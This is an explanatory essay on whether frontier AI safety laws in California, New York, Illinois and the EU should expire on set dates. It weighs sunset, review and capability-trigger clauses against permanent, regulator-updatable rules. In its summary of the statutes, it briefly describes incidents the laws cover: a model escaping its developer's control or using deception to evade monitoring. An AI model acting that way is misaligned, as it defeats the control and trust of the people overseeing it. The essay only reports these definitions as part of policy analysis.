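# Whether frontier AI safety laws should carry expiry dates

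## What an expiry date does to a frontier AI law

An expiry date, which lawyers usually call a sunset clause, is a provision that ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Renewal requires a new legislative act, which may also change the text. Without one, the law lapses, even if nobody wanted it to.

Lawmakers are now arguing over whether laws on the most capable AI systems should carry an expiry date. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on catastrophic risks from these systems, and the European Union's AI Act also has rules for them. None of the four laws has an expiry date. Congress had bills on the subject but had enacted none by mid-November 2026, when the law firm Crowell & Moring surveyed them in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

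### Whom the laws cover and what they require

The three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This number is the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model. Training computation is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. According to the text of California's law, SB 53, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the officials who review the law's definitions must aim for ones that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify.

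The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The laws target "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

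The central duty is to publish a safety framework (the statutes call it a "frontier AI framework"), which is a developer's plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft. The laws set no minimum standard for any of these topics. The company writes its own plan and must then follow it, and a breach can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sets the same maximum for a first violation and raises it to $3 million for each later one. Illinois uses the New York figures.

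When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Much of the report is product information, such as intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

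California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has grounds to believe one has occurred. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model using deception to get around its developer's monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

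Illinois is the only US jurisdiction that requires an outside audit, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), which says the three state laws look like a coordinated set. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, and the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

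California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against employees who handle safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. New York's amended act has no equivalent section.

The European rules cover similar ground for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They include a duty to report serious incidents, which the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* locates in Article 55(1)(c). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of the state and European approaches by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the outlines of frontier regulation may be converging, but that governments still disagree on definitions and scope.

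In the text of California's law, the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough. So if such a law lapsed, the frameworks might stay on company websites, but the legal duty to have one and the penalty for breaking it would end.

### One audit duty under four clauses

The clauses that lawmakers propose are easy to confuse because all of them are meant to keep the law up to date. They differ in what happens if the legislature does nothing.

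A hypothetical law requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year, starting on January 1, 2028. It also sets a deadline of December 31, 2030, and the legislature passes nothing before then. What are a developer's obligations on January 1, 2031?

When a frontier AI law that requires audits expires, developers no longer have to undergo them, even if most lawmakers think the audits are useful. The requirement continues only if lawmakers have passed a statute to keep it.

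A review clause has the opposite result. It requires an evaluation of the law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the review finds. In this example, a state agency would have to report by the deadline on whether the audits work. On January 1 the developer must still arrange its next audit, even if the agency concludes that the audits are worthless or never finishes its report. Only a new act, or a regulator given the power by the law, can remove the audit requirement.

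A sunrise clause delays a law's duties until a stated condition is met. The invented law might provide that audits begin once the state has certified five qualified auditors. If the state has certified only three by the end of 2030, no developer has ever had to undergo an audit, and none has to on January 1. If it certified the fifth in 2029, the audit duty began then, without another vote, and continues. Under a sunrise clause in SB 53, the section on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, becomes operative only after a budget act or another measure provides the money.

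A capability trigger attaches a legal consequence to a finding that AI systems can do a specified thing. The finding can start, continue or end a duty, so a developer learns little from the label alone. Suppose the invented law ends audits on December 31, 2030 unless a public testing body has found that some frontier model can carry out a damaging cyberattack without human help. The audits continue if the body has made that finding and stop if it tested and found no such ability. Under this wording, they also stop if the body never ran the test, perhaps because it lacked staff or access to the newest models. Different drafting could keep the audits going in that case.

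Enacted law already contains something close to capability triggers, though companies write them. Each safety framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the protections it applies as a result. But whether the state laws apply depends on computation and, for the heavier duties, revenue.

The fallback position is the law that remains in force if the legislature passes nothing. A permanent law stays in force unchanged, while an expiring law loses the provisions its expiry date covers. A legislature could let the audit requirements expire and keep incident reporting, or let the whole act expire.

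The fallback is harder to work out where federal and state law overlap. Preemption, a federal provision that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject, can also carry an expiry date. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that one draft in Congress would block certain state AI laws for three years unless Congress renewed the block. SB 53 gives way only "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", so it would remain on the books during the block and could presumably apply again afterwards. If a federal law paired temporary safety duties with permanent preemption, states still could not enforce their own duties once the federal ones lapsed, and the fallback would be close to nothing. If the duties were permanent and the preemption temporary, developers would face both federal and state rules once the preemption expired.

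### What lapse does in law

When a law expires, its duties end, but violators normally remain liable for what they did while it was in force. Section 109 of title 1 of the United States Code, *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2023), sets this rule for federal statutes. Unless a temporary statute expressly provides otherwise, any penalty, forfeiture or liability incurred under it survives its expiry, and courts treat the statute as still in force for the purpose of enforcing them.

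If the invented audit law were a federal statute, a developer that skipped its 2030 audit would still be liable in 2031, and the government could bring the case after the law had expired, but skipping an audit in 2031 would not be a violation. This partly answers the worry that companies could ignore a law in its last months, because they would still face penalties after it ended. Section 109 covers only federal statutes, however. A state law's expiry would fall under that state's own rules, so a careful drafter would state in the act that liability survives expiry.

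A frontier law contains more than penalties, and the federal rule does not clearly protect its other provisions. The state laws require developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, which is a continuing duty rather than a liability already incurred. If that duty expired with the law, a company with no lawsuit pending might be free to discard the records that an investigator would need to prove an earlier violation.

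An expiry date could also cast doubt on the confidentiality of old incident reports. Reports filed with the three states are exempt from public-records requests. In Illinois, the exemption appears in both the AI act and the state's Freedom of Information Act, which defines its exemption by referring to the AI act. If the AI act expired without a saving provision, the Freedom of Information Act would refer to a subsection no longer in force, and a court might have to decide whether old reports on security failures were still confidential.

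An agency can make binding rules only under a power that a statute gives it. The New York act authorizes an office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt regulations that implement the act, and allows it to consider additional reporting and publication requirements. If the act lapsed, those regulations would lose their legal basis unless another statute supported them. Renewing the act later would not automatically restore them. The legislature would have to preserve them expressly, or the office might have to adopt them again.

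Companies could also lose protection from local rules. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the subject to the state. If an expiry date covered those provisions, local governments could legislate again once it passed. Even developers that dislike a state law may prefer it to many local ones.

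### What the enacted laws provide

The statutes show how far lawmakers have already planned for change. The New York entries reflect the amendment that the governor signed on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm alert). The European Union entries follow the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Law | Expiry date | Review clause | Power to update definitions without a new act |
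|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | Yearly, first due by January 1, 2027; covers three definitions | None; the Department of Technology only recommends changes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | None | Yearly report from January 1, 2028, with recommended updates "if any" | None stated; the office may add reporting duties by rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Yearly report, first due by January 1, 2029, with recommended updates "if any" | None stated |
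| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | None | European Commission reports on the whole act by August 2, 2029, then every four years | Yes; the Commission can change the compute threshold |

The state reviews are modest. California's is more specific than the others. Every year, the Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still cover the right models and companies, but it does not have to assess whether transparency reports or incident reports are useful. The New York and Illinois reports can recommend changes to any part of the act, or no change. None of the three states requires an official finding on whether the law's benefits outweigh its burdens, and in all three a recommendation to move the compute threshold takes effect only if the legislature votes for it.

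The European arrangement differs on that last point. The Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block. This power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. An ordinary expiry date would instead end the power if nobody acted.

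The state laws set no expiry dates for their AI duties, though Illinois legislators had an example in their own act. The act reprints exemptions from the state's public-records law, and one of them, for images from license-plate readers, stops applying on July 1, 2028. The text does not record whether legislators considered an expiry date for the AI duties.

Supporters of expiry dates argue that early rules may stay in force after the facts that justified them have changed, so the next frontier AI laws should end on a fixed date unless lawmakers vote to renew them. Opponents want permanent laws that a regulator can update, because a safeguard with an expiry date could lapse just as the risks grow. Others would tie the end of a law to what AI systems can do. Much of the disagreement is about whether permanent rules are in fact hard to change, whether legislatures renew expiring laws in time,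 and whether keeping a bad rule too long does more harm than losing a good one too soon.

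## The case for expiry dates: early rules may outlast the facts behind them

Supporters of expiry dates do not claim to know which parts of today's frontier AI laws are mistaken. They argue that nobody can know yet, and that lawmakers should plan for being wrong. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Lawmakers know little about how frontier models and their risks will develop.
2. Some of the rules they write now will therefore turn out to be wrong.
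3. A wrong rule tends to stay, because repeal takes a majority and companies have adapted to the rule.
4. An expiry date makes the people who want to keep the rule find the majority instead.
5. By the time they have to find it, everyone knows more.

### Why a wrong rule might stay

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, has made this case in several essays. In *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, he writes that even the people who build AI models are unsure why the models behave as they do, and that nobody can predict how today's rules will affect what developers do next. He and Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, give the compute threshold as an example in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025). Legislators chose it to single out the very largest models, but Dickinson and Frazier say that many more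 models than intended have crossed such thresholds or soon will. Computation may also be a poor guide to the harms legislators had in mind. The revenue test in the three state laws reduces this problem by exempting small companies from the heavier duties.

Once a statute is in force, companies organize their business around it, and the people who handle compliance gain an interest in keeping it. Dickinson and Frazier call such laws "sticky". Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* gives an example from trucking. US regulations require a driver who stops a truck at the roadside to set out warning triangles, but a driverless truck has nobody to do it. Warning lights on the truck would serve the same purpose, but regulators have not approved them, and some unions want to keep the rule. The rule remains even though changing it would not require a vote in Congress. However, a few striking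 cases cannot show how common the problem is.

Gersen (2007) recounts in *Temporary Legislation* that members of the first US Congress had much the same argument over a tariff law, the Impost Act. Some thought an expiry date unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that, without one, the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison's proposal to include an expiry date won.

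Gerry's reply explains how an expiry date shifts the burden from a law's opponents to its defenders. Repealing a permanent law normally requires the agreement of both houses and the president (or, in a state, the governor), as does renewing an expiring one. Any one of the three can therefore keep a permanent law in place or let an expiring one lapse. Dickinson and Frazier describe this as a change in the burden of proof, with evidence needed to justify renewing each rule. But an expiry date moves only the burden of finding votes, because legislators can renew a useless law without evidence or let a good one lapse.

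### When a second decision is better than the first

Jacob Gersen, then at the University of Chicago Law School, built his theory on staged decisions. A legislature that passes a permanent law decides with what it knows at the time. If the law instead expires after a set period, the legislature must decide again, when it knows at least as much and probably more. It is then more likely to choose the best policy, provided that information determines its choice.

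Gersen's claim holds only if the question has a right answer that facts could reveal. Data could show whether outside auditors catch failures that companies' own checks miss, but three more years of data will not settle how much risk the public should accept for faster progress. Legislators must also have had a good chance of being wrong the first time. If they probably got the rule right, an expiry date makes them pass it again just to keep it, and gives opponents another chance to defeat it.

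The case for an expiry date is stronger for some parts of a frontier law than for others. The compute threshold rests on a guess about how training computation relates to danger, and that guess could be badly wrong within a few years. The argument for making a duty to report that a model has escaped its developer's control temporary is much weaker, because that duty doesn't depend on such a guess.

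Gersen also expects expiry dates to help when fear distorts judgment. People often overestimate risks that are new, vivid or catastrophic, which puts legislators under pressure to act on poor information. A temporary law lets them act while putting off the long-term commitment until the alarm has faded. But he notes that the public may also underestimate a risk before it materializes. If people are underestimating the risks of frontier AI, there is no excessive alarm to wait out, and an expiry date could end the law while they are still too complacent to renew it.

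Frontier developers know far more about their models than legislators do, and they have reasons to withhold unflattering facts. Gersen argues that repeated votes make lobbyists more accurate, because legislators can punish anyone who misled them the first time when the law comes up for renewal. He expects the effect to be largest where companies and legislators would otherwise deal with each other only once. It is probably smaller for large AI companies, which have reason to lobby on new bills every year.

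Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, and Simon Levin, a Princeton ecologist, make a similar case about financial laws in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021). Congress passes major financial laws after crises, when it knows little about what went wrong and even less about what to do. Romano and Levin argue that these laws are then hard to change, while financial markets keep innovating in ways that can undermine them. Some provisions will predictably prove unsuitable or inadequate, or have effects that nobody understood. They would therefore have both the statute and the regulations made under it expire after a fixed period unless lawmakers re-enact them. They say lawmakers should use each re-enactment to improve the rules, not simply to keep or discard them, and compare this to the way mutation and recombination let a species adapt. Romano had earlier proposed combining expiry with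 an automatic review of how the regulations had worked, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018).

Frontier AI fits much of this description, because information is scarce and the industry changes quickly. But California, New York and Illinois wrote their laws to prevent a catastrophe, whereas Romano and Levin are concerned with laws that follow one. Their argument would apply more strongly to a statute that a legislature rushed through after a major AI accident.

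### Frazier's model law

In *Avoiding Policy Malpractice*, Frazier suggests a clause that ends an AI law after two years unless it is renewed. He also recommends a sunrise clause, which delays enforcement until the agency has staff and money, and companies understand what they must do. Frazier (2025) drafts a whole federal statute, the UNITE-AI Act, in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*.

The draft would stop states from regulating how developers train and distribute AI models for three years, unless Congress extended the ban. States could still regulate how people use AI within their borders. A state that wanted its own rule on model development could ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology for a waiver. A law allowed under a waiver would have to expire within 18 months of taking effect, which Frazier says is roughly how long major advances in models take.

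Frazier wants these state laws to be experiments, with a stated problem, a testable hypothesis and an analysis of results. A state would have to measure its law's effects on the targeted harm and on local AI research and business, and publish interim and final reports. The draft authorizes federal grants for this work. At least six months before the three-year ban ended, a commission of experts would meet to advise Congress on what should follow.

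He has also proposed building randomized trials into AI laws. Some developers would follow one procedure for testing models or reporting on their training, others would follow a different one, and the legislature would adopt whichever worked better. This would be hard to do with frontier models because the heavier duties fall on few companies, so a difference in results between the two groups might reflect the companies rather than the procedures.

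Frazier's draft would leave almost no rules in place if Congress failed to act. The ban would lapse after three years, and every state law operating under a waiver would end with it. States would have to pass again any laws that the ban had displaced. The draft also contains no federal safety duties for developers. The argument from uncertainty does not require this result, and another drafter could let the displaced state laws resume.

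Frazier and Dickinson would leave most AI harms to the courts, which would apply existing law on negligence, defective products and defamation case by case. They would use temporary statutes only for specific gaps, which is partly why they can tolerate a statute lapsing. A lapse is a bigger problem for someone who thinks a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late.

### Schrepel's alternative to a fixed date

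Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, agrees that nobody can write a rule for AI that will still fit years later. His main example is the EU AI Act. Officials first designed it around the sectors in which people would use AI. Then ChatGPT and similar systems arrived. People could use them in almost any sector, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through.

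In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) assessed eight EU digital laws against 14 criteria for adaptability. About three-quarters required collecting some data on their effects, but only the Digital Services Act required real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. Six used phrases such as "where appropriate" that made reviews optional. In all eight, only the European Commission could start a revision.

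Schrepel would keep basic principles in the statute and move technical details, such as compute thresholds, into rules that regulators can change quickly. The AI Act already does this for its own compute threshold. Regulators would continuously receive machine-readable data. National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could each start a review once events crossed a preset threshold. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, he suggests basing that threshold on the number of reported incidents or the compliance costs of small companies.

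An expiry date stays fixed whatever happens in the meantime. The law in the earlier example requires yearly audits from 2028 and expires at the end of 2030. The legislature must vote by then even if nothing has changed, and nothing forces it to vote earlier if the audits prove useless in their first year. Under Schrepel's approach, high audit costs could start a revision in 2028, and the audits would presumably continue while lawmakers worked on it. Neither of his essays explains what happens if the lawmakers then fail to agree. He writes that specific rules must die for a regulatory system to live, but he doesn't say when.

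His scheme also depends on lawmakers continuing to want flexible rules. *Future-Proof Regulation against the Test of Time*, a study of EU telecommunications law, concluded that a separation between fixed aims and adjustable tools is unlikely to last, because legislatures lose their commitment to the principles that made a law adaptable.

### Getting a law past its skeptics

People who think today's AI rules are too weak may also want an expiry date if no law would pass without one. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes a common claim that expiry dates make laws easier to pass, partly because they help the parties compromise.

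Gersen's arithmetic shows why this might work. Suppose a law is worth *v* a year to a group that discounts each successive year by a further factor of δ. A permanent law is then worth *v*/(1 − δ), while a law that lasts *n* years is worth *v*(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). The same formulas apply to costs. If a rule costs a company $1 million a year and δ is 0.9, a permanent rule costs it $10 million in present value and a three-year rule only $2.71 million, so the company has much less reason to fight the three-year rule.

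The difference shrinks if the company expects renewal. With an 80 percent chance that the legislature makes the rule permanent after three years, the expected cost rises to about $8.5 million. So an expiry date appeals to skeptics who expect the law to lapse or trust that the evidence will prove them right. The law's supporters will accept the date only if they expect the law to be renewed or the evidence to support it.

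Gersen concludes that a temporary law almost certainly takes less effort to pass at first than a permanent one. But he thinks that passing and then renewing a law with a term as short as three years probably takes more effort than passing a permanent law once. When he adds the effort of defending a permanent law against repeal, he cannot say which kind takes more overall. In *Good Policymaking*, Frazier warns that legislators may win over opponents by promising a faithful review and then make the law permanent without one.

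### Compliance with a law that may not last

A company may not spend much on complying with a law that it expects to expire. Frazier concedes that a vague expiry clause can leave companies guessing how far to change their operations. Gersen adds that if companies respond halfheartedly because they expect the law to lapse, it can look ineffective, and legislators may drop a rule that would have worked had it been permanent.

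An expiry date can change how a developer complies with a law. For example, a developer might have the choice of building an automated system for detecting safety incidents for $6 million or paying staff $2 million a year to look for them by hand. If the law lasts 18 months, manual checks are cheaper, at $3 million. If the law is permanent, the automated system pays for itself in three years. An evaluation of the temporary law would then measure the manual checks, which might miss more incidents.

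The size of the problem depends on the duty. A company can publish a safety framework or report an incident without much long-term investment. But protecting model weights from theft may require expensive changes to buildings and computer systems, and an auditing firm may not train specialists for a market that could vanish in 18 months. A longer term would help. Gersen expects companies to treat a temporary law as permanent while its end is still far off, and he gives ten years as an example of a long term. But over ten years, a bad rule can do much of the damage that expiry was supposed to prevent.

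This disruption to planning is one reason Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, recommends a general presumption against expiry dates. She also argues that expiry dates let legislators extract more from interest groups, which must keep returning to protect their provisions. Much of her evidence comes from tax law, where members of Congress used expiry dates to make tax cuts look cheaper under budget rules. She would relax the presumption for emergency and experimental laws. A frontier AI law could qualify as experimental, but only if someone tested its effects.

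### Paying for the evidence

Researchers will learn more over time about what frontier models can do, whether or not a law requires it. Gersen thinks temporary laws work best with this kind of outside knowledge, because companies' expectations about renewal do not distort it. Learning whether the law itself worked is harder and requires funding.

A law's effect is even harder to judge when the disasters it aims to prevent are rare. Suppose a law halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 18 months is then about 99.25 percent with the law and 98.5 percent without it, so legislators would learn almost nothing from a quiet year and a half. They would have to judge the law by audit findings, incident reports and the changes companies made, and an 18-month law with a yearly audit might produce only one round of audit reports.

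Existing state sunset reviews give an idea of the work involved. The Mercatus Center, a research center that studies regulation, says they normally include data collection, interviews, financial audits and a search of records, usually every four to twelve years. Ryan Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which favors sunset laws. Even so, he writes in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a study across US states, that the dates become "symbolic deadlines" without a credible threat of expiry and serious review. His evidence concerns state agencies and their regulations, so it applies only indirectly to a statute on frontier AI.

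Frazier's model law addresses part of this objection with its reporting duties, grants and commission. He also suggests that university AI law centers could evaluate laws independently. But he and Dickinson doubt that legislators will fund evaluators or revisit their own choices, because voters reward visible action.

Legislators may also ignore an evaluation after paying for it. Gersen cites a federal tax credit for employers who hired from certain groups. Congress extended it and later made it permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one lapsed, and not at all on the temporary policy itself.

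An adequately funded review clause could produce the same evidence without the risk of the law lapsing. An expiry date adds a vote that legislators cannot put off without losing the law. Frazier's figures give mixed evidence on whether reviews need that pressure to bring about changes. Between 2001 and 2006, nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations and changed very few of them. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 percent of the time, even though no expiry date forced them to.

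## The case for permanent laws that regulators can update

Opponents of expiry dates expect the risk of a catastrophe to grow as AI systems become more capable. Legislators who choose an expiry date today cannot know how dangerous those systems will be when it arrives. Because doing nothing is the easiest course for a legislature, the law could lapse just when people need it most, without anyone having decided to end it. Opponents would rather keep the law in force and let a regulator change the parts that go out of date.

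### Rising risk and a fixed date

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) judged that the models then on the market did not yet appear able to severely harm public safety, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, by 2025 several companies had warned that their newest models might help people create biological threats, and several had caught people using their models for cyberattacks. In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), the legal researchers Winter and Bullock cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. They added that releasing a model like it to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

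More capable models could also reduce some risks. Anderljung and colleagues say that AI tools for finding software flaws may eventually help defenders more than attackers, if defenders patch the flaws quickly enough. Winter and Bullock suggest that a powerful system in the right hands might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. So nobody can be sure that the danger will be greater in 2031 than it is now. The argument against expiry dates still works if the danger could be much greater by then and legislators cannot tell in advance.

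The abilities of AI models could also change abruptly. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error falls as they add data and computation, but not which specific abilities it will gain. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compare these sudden changes to water freezing once it is cold enough. One of their examples is OpenAI's o3 model, which solved over 25 percent of a set of very hard mathematics problems when earlier models had solved 2 percent. A similar jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks could come a month before or after a law expires.

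The invented law described earlier requires yearly audits and expires at the end of 2030. Suppose that in October of that year, a public testing body finds that a new model can carry out a damaging cyberattack without human help. Both houses want to keep the audits, but one wants to extend them to smaller companies and the other wants to exempt some large ones. Each would rather renew the old law than lose it, but expects the other to give way first. If neither does by December 31, the audits end, whereas under a permanent law they would continue despite the deadlock.

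Congress has let security laws lapse before, and it passes few laws of any kind. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that became law in 2023. This is an argument for both sides, because Congress would struggle both to renew an expiring law and to repair a permanent one. Many state legislatures pass hundreds of substantive bills a year, according to ARI, so both dangers are probably smaller there.

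If a frontier AI law's reporting duties expired, companies would no longer have to tell the state about serious incidents. Legislators might then not find out that they needed to reinstate the law.

### Mistakes that a later law cannot undo

An outdated reporting duty costs money until someone repeals it, but the cost may be small. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced systems regularly report their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. Winter and Bullock say this would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. Their estimate leaves out the staff time spent preparing the reports, but even a generous allowance for that would be minor for companies of this size.

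A failure to protect a dangerous model's weights could be irreversible. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms, as Anderljung and colleagues recount. Nobody can recall a file once people have copied it. If the legal duty to protect weights lapsed for three months and thieves took the weights of a far more dangerous model in that time, restoring the duty would not get them back.

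Kolt and colleagues give a more general reason why the two mistakes may differ in kind. They argue that when harm spreads quickly through connected systems, the losses from waiting often multiply, while the losses from acting early often just add up. Extra safeguards that cost $1 million a month would cost $6 million over half a year. Damage that started at $1 million and doubled every month would reach $64 million in the same time. Kolt and colleagues draw the comparison from pandemics, where closing borders does the most good before the disease has spread and before anyone knows much about it. The measure may no longer work by the time officials have good evidence.

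If harm spreads in the way Kolt and colleagues describe, legislators who wait for better information may get it too late to use. This counts against one of the main arguments for expiry dates, that legislators should decide again later because they will know more.

However, Kolt and colleagues discuss when regulators should step in, not expiry dates, and they offer an analogy rather than measurements of AI harms. They expect AI systems with few connections to other systems to pose less severe risks. The argument from irreversible harm also requires that a lapse in the law make the harm more likely. A company that has guarded its model weights for years will probably keep doing so when the law expires, because the weights are valuable to it. But it might stop paying for outside audits or put less effort into reporting embarrassing incidents. The argument therefore most strongly supports permanent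 duties that prevent serious harm and that companies would otherwise drop.

### How strict early rules can do lasting harm

A safety rule can also do harm that lasts after the rule is gone. Anderljung and colleagues support regulation but list several ways it could backfire. Compliance costs could slow innovation, companies could move to countries with lighter rules, and governments could abuse their power over the technology. Requiring developers to get a government license to release a model, and perhaps to train one, could also concentrate power in the companies that hold licenses.

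Repealing a law might not reverse its effects. Suppose a country requires a license to train frontier models and abolishes the requirement after six years. Anyone may then enter the market, but the licensed companies will have had six years to win customers and hire the best researchers. A laboratory that moved abroad in the second year may have no reason to come back.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a country could partly address the problem of companies moving away by applying its rules to the models that people there are allowed to use, wherever the developer trained them. A company that wanted to sell there would then gain little by moving. This would work better for a large market such as the United States or the European Union than for a small one, which a developer might abandon.

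Winter and Bullock see nuclear power as a warning, writing that removing regulatory barriers to it could have prevented air pollution that has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. Those deaths are as irreversible as any that a weapon might cause. They also reject the idea that an extreme risk automatically outweighs every benefit, because the benefits of advanced AI might be just as extreme. They add that if democracies restrict AI research, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue it.

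These objections are much stronger against licenses and bans than against the three state laws, which mostly require disclosure and spare small companies the heavier duties. Such duties seem unlikely to drive a laboratory abroad or keep a startup out of the market. A legislature could do lasting damage by keeping a licensing system too long or by losing it too soon, so legislators can't decide whether to make it permanent based on the risk of irreversible harm alone. Anderljung and colleagues would require licenses only for the highest-risk AI activities, where other approaches appear inadequate.

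### Broad principles with detail from a regulator

People who want permanent laws still have to deal with outdated rules, and one way is to put less detail in the statute. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes specific rules, such as a ban on driving faster than 70 miles per hour, from broad principles, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. An AI rule might require developers to test models for dangerous abilities with a particular protocol, while a principle would require them to reduce risks to an acceptable level and leave them to work out how.

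Specific rules go out of date faster because they depend on what people knew when they wrote them. For several years, developers trained models to refuse harmful requests mainly with human ratings of their answers. Later research suggested that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behavior might work better. If a statute had required training with human ratings, companies would have had to keep using the older method. They could have used either method under a statute that required them to prevent misuse.

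Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and adding rules as good practice becomes clear. They think legislators or regulators can already list the information developers must report, but should leave open how developers prevent misuse. Standards organizations could instead set targets, such as how well a model must resist attempts to trick it into ignoring its safeguards.

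Principles need closer supervision than rules, because an official cannot check compliance against a list. Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. Regulators would need the power to investigate companies and correct inadequate practices, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices.

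This gives the government more power than the three state laws, which don't let officials reject a weak safety framework. ARI complains that nothing in California's SB 53 stops a company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also abandon a commitment by publishing a new version of its policy. A regulator with the powers Schuett and colleagues describe could reject either the declaration or the change. But companies would know less about what the law required until the regulator had judged their practices. Schuett and colleagues think frontier developers can cope with this uncertainty because they are few and rich.

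They also list conditions under which they would prefer more detailed rules. These include that adequate safety measures exist for legislators to write into law, and that universities or others outside the companies can develop such measures just as well as the companies can. They did not think the conditions held in 2024, though they expected some to change.

American nuclear regulation gives some support to the idea that regulators can correct a permanent regime. Officials began with detailed requirements for power plants. These proved burdensome and failed to prevent major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island, so from the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved toward broader principles. No expiry date forced the change, but it came more than ten years after the 1979 accident, which would be a very long time in AI. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators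 initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology first. AI regulators, by contrast, start out knowing less than the companies.

### Thresholds that can move

Legislators can also let a regulator change particular numbers and definitions. Winter and Bullock use SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to show why this matters. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have had to pass a new act to cover such models.

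Earlier versions of the bill left more of the definition to a regulator. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure startups that the law would never apply to them. A definition that officials can change protects small companies less, because officials might later lower the threshold. A legislature could limit this risk by setting a minimum company size in the statute and letting the regulator adjust only the technical test for models.

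ARI makes a similar case for flexibility in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. It accepts that California can probably amend its own law when necessary, because its legislature is so active. But it worries that Congress might copy the text into federal law, which can take years to amend even when there is general agreement that it needs to change. The whole country could then be left with an outdated standard.

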